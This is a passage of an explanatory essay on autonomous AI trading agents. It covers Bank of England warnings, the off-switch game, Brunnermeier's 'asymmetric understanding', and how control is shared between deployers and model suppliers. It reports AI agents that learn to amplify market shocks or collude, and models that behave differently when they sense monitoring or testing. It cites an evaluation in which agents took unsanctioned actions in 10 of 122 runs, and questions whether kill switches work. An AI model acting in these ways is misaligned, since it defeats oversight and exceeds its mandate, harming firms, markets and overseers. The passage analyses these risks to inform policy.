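Jonathan Hall, a former investment banker and an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, examined this problem in finance in *Monsters in the deep* (Hall, 2024). He considered "deep trading agents" that would work semi-autonomously and that their human traders would only partly understand (Milliken, 2024, *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*). According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep*, Hall worried that agents trading on estimates of value could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and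 that agents analysing the flow of orders could learn to amplify shocks.

Such an agent breaks the delegation model's assumption that a failure costs the firm money. Suppose a fund has bet £500 million on falling prices, and its agent learns that heavy selling during a shock pushes prices down another 2%. The fund makes about £10 million on the bet, minus the cost of the selling. L is then negative, so however high p is, a profit-seeking firm would keep approval only because of a penalty or its managers' scruples.

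Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis* reports that Hall recommended extensive training and testing in sandboxes with many agents. This makes sense because testing an agent alone can't show whether it would set off others. But a trading firm won't lend its best software to competitors, so the other agents in the sandbox would have to be imitations.

In October 2025 Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In *Principals and Agents*, a Bank of England speech of 11 November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. This warning about what agents could do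 is consistent with his earlier statement, which covered only the risk at the time.

An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can ask. Shahidi and colleagues treat knowing when to act and when to defer as a central part of designing an agent. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors analysed a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). For example, an agent might be considering a trade that has a 60% chance of gaining its principal £10 million and a 40% chance of losing £10 million. Trading at once is worth £2 million on average. Asking a person who always judges correctly is worth £6 million on average, because that person would block a bad trade. The agent should therefore ask unless the delay costs more than £4 million.

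An agent that treats its stated objective as complete has no such doubt and no reason to ask. Asking also helps only if the reviewer has good judgment. If the reviewer is right only 60% of the time, asking is worth £2 million on average, the same as trading at once, and any delay makes asking the worse choice.

### When people can't follow the agent

Brunnermeier (2026) considers a future in which reviewers are usually in that position. Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, wrote the paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, for the Jackson Hole symposium of central bankers in August 2026. Economists normally study asymmetric information, where one side knows a fact that the other doesn't. The seller of a used car may know that the gearbox is failing, for example, but the buyer knows what a gearbox is and can pay a mechanic to check it. Under what Brunnermeier calls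 "asymmetric understanding", the agent bases its decisions on categories that people don't have, so they wouldn't know what to check. Meanwhile, the agent can learn how people think and respond.

He defines understanding relative to a question. Let M be someone's picture of the world, M′ the same picture with more correct detail, and i a change in policy or circumstances. The person understands if, for every such M′ and i,

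‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

where a is the answer to the question and ε is the largest error that doesn't matter. In other words, more detail wouldn't change the answer, even if the world changed in the ways the question covers.

A good track record doesn't meet this standard. Brunnermeier gives the example of a trading system trained to maximise risk-adjusted returns on data from decades of falling interest rates. It may in effect learn to hold long-dated bonds, which did well throughout that data. Its manager could predict its results for years by assuming that it seeks the best return, but would be wrong as soon as rates began to rise. If it held £1 billion of bonds whose price falls about 15% for each percentage-point rise in rates, a two-point rise would cost roughly £300 million.

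His example of a machine surpassing expert judgment is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In 2016 it played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, but the move helped it win the game. A reviewer with the power to veto moves might well have blocked it. A reviewer on a trading desk who sees an equally strange order has to decide whether it is a brilliant trade or a malfunction, and the two will sometimes look the same.

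Testing doesn't fully solve this. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which models changed their behaviour when they had cues that someone was monitoring or testing them. He notes that the experiments show this can happen but don't measure how often it does in ordinary use. He also cites a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Those were cyber tests with the model providers' safeguards switched off, so the rate is weak evidence of how agents would behave at a bank. But at that rate, a firm that ran 20 tests would have about an 18% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

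Misleading tests can lead a firm to give up control against its own interest. If testing puts p at 1% when it is really 5%, the hypothetical dealer expects to lose £2 million a year but loses £10 million on average, more than the £8 million it gains. A firm can make this mistake even without spillovers, and liability wouldn't prevent it.

Brunnermeier's remedies go against recent trends in finance. He wants segmented markets that preserve a human fallback, so that if agents fail in one segment, people can still trade in another. This would make markets less efficient in normal times, because a buyer in one segment couldn't easily trade with a seller in another. According to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Breeden has suggested a related safeguard for banks, "enhanced recovery", which would let one bank take over another's basic functions during a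 disruption.

Brunnermeier also wants regulators to replace finely tuned rules with strict, blunt ones, and central banks to give up "constructive ambiguity", or staying vague about when they will step in. Suppose a central bank secretly plans to buy bonds once yields rise by one percentage point. Agents that have studied every past speech and intervention might estimate the trigger closely and trade ahead of it. They couldn't do that if the decision depended on a truly random draw, which he thinks would remain robust.

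Finally, he argues that alignment must come from within the agent, through incomplete reward functions. This seems close to the agent that asks because it isn't sure what its owner wants. He calls circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion" in this scenario. That seems right for a switch that someone must know when to press, but too pessimistic about simple limits, since a cap on an agent's position works whether or not anyone understands the agent.

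Brunnermeier describes the policy ideas as speculative and thinks AI's benefits probably outweigh its risks. His strongest claim is that people could not interpret an agent's decisions even in principle. This goes beyond the computer science he cites, which treats explainability as a matter of degree. It is also less convincing for language-model agents, whose picture of the world comes largely from human writing. But the weaker claim, that people cannot interpret these decisions in practice, is hard to dismiss because researchers still disagree so much about even simple Q-learning programs.

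### Who can change or stop the model

A deployer that rents a model shares control of its agent with the supplier. Their powers differ.

| Power | Deployer | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's instructions, tools and limits | Yes | Usually not |
| Change or withdraw the model | Only if it runs its own copy | Yes, if it hosts the model |
| Stop one firm's agent | Yes | Yes, by ending access |
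| Stop the agents of every firm that rents the model | No | Yes |
| Cancel orders already in the market | Yes | No |

The supplier's power to stop an agent is cruder than the deployer's. If the supplier ends access at noon, an order the agent placed at 11:59 stays in the market until the deployer's software cancels it. The supplier also usually can't see what the agent has bought, so it can't tell whether stopping the agent would leave the firm safe or with only one of two paired trades done.

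The supplier also has different incentives. Software contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability at around a year's fees. If the invented dealer pays £1 million a year for its model, a faulty update could cost the dealer £200 million and the supplier £1 million. But a supplier with 500 clients can lose many of them after one public failure, so its reputation may give it a stronger reason to be careful than any single contract.

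When many firms use the same supplier's model, a small change to it can cause a large move in the market. Suppose 40 funds each let this model manage £500 million of bonds, and an update makes it slightly more cautious. Each fund's agent sells 10% of its bonds, or £50 million, which may be too little to worry anyone at the fund. Together they sell £2 billion, possibly on the same morning. No fund has changed its instructions, and the supplier may not know that its update affects bond trading.

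Outside suppliers already provide more than half of the AI systems that British financial firms consider most important, though few of those systems trade. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Using different suppliers might not be enough to prevent those agents from acting alike. A speaker at an event covered in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* argued that human traders differ partly because each can take in only some of the available information. More capable AI systems would have fewer such limits, so they could reach similar conclusions even if different companies built them.

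The cost of training models affects whether the number of suppliers grows or shrinks. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build their own models, from companies such as Harvey and Sierra, which adapt other companies' models to particular tasks. Training has high fixed costs, while running an agent has mostly variable ones. A £1 billion training cost spread over 1,000 clients comes to £1 million each, but spread over ten clients it comes to £100 million each.

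Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether successful agent companies will need to own their models. If they do, the market for agents will probably become about as concentrated as the market for models. If they don't, many companies could sell agents, but the model owners would still decide who gets access and on what terms. Agent companies can differentiate themselves by using their own data, which might also make their agents trade less alike. Regulators could supervise a concentrated industry more easily because they would have fewer companies to question, but each mistake would affect more deployers.

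Recent cloud outages led the Bank of England to advise financial institutions against relying on a single provider of critical software, as Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. A second supplier is an imperfect backup for an AI agent because the replacement model may respond differently to the same instructions. A firm that switches during a crisis therefore puts a partly untested agent in charge of its positions. The firm could test both models regularly, at roughly twice the cost.

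A firm that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids some of these problems, because nobody else can change or withdraw that copy. But if the model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the developer can only publish a warning, and every firm running a copy has to notice it and act.
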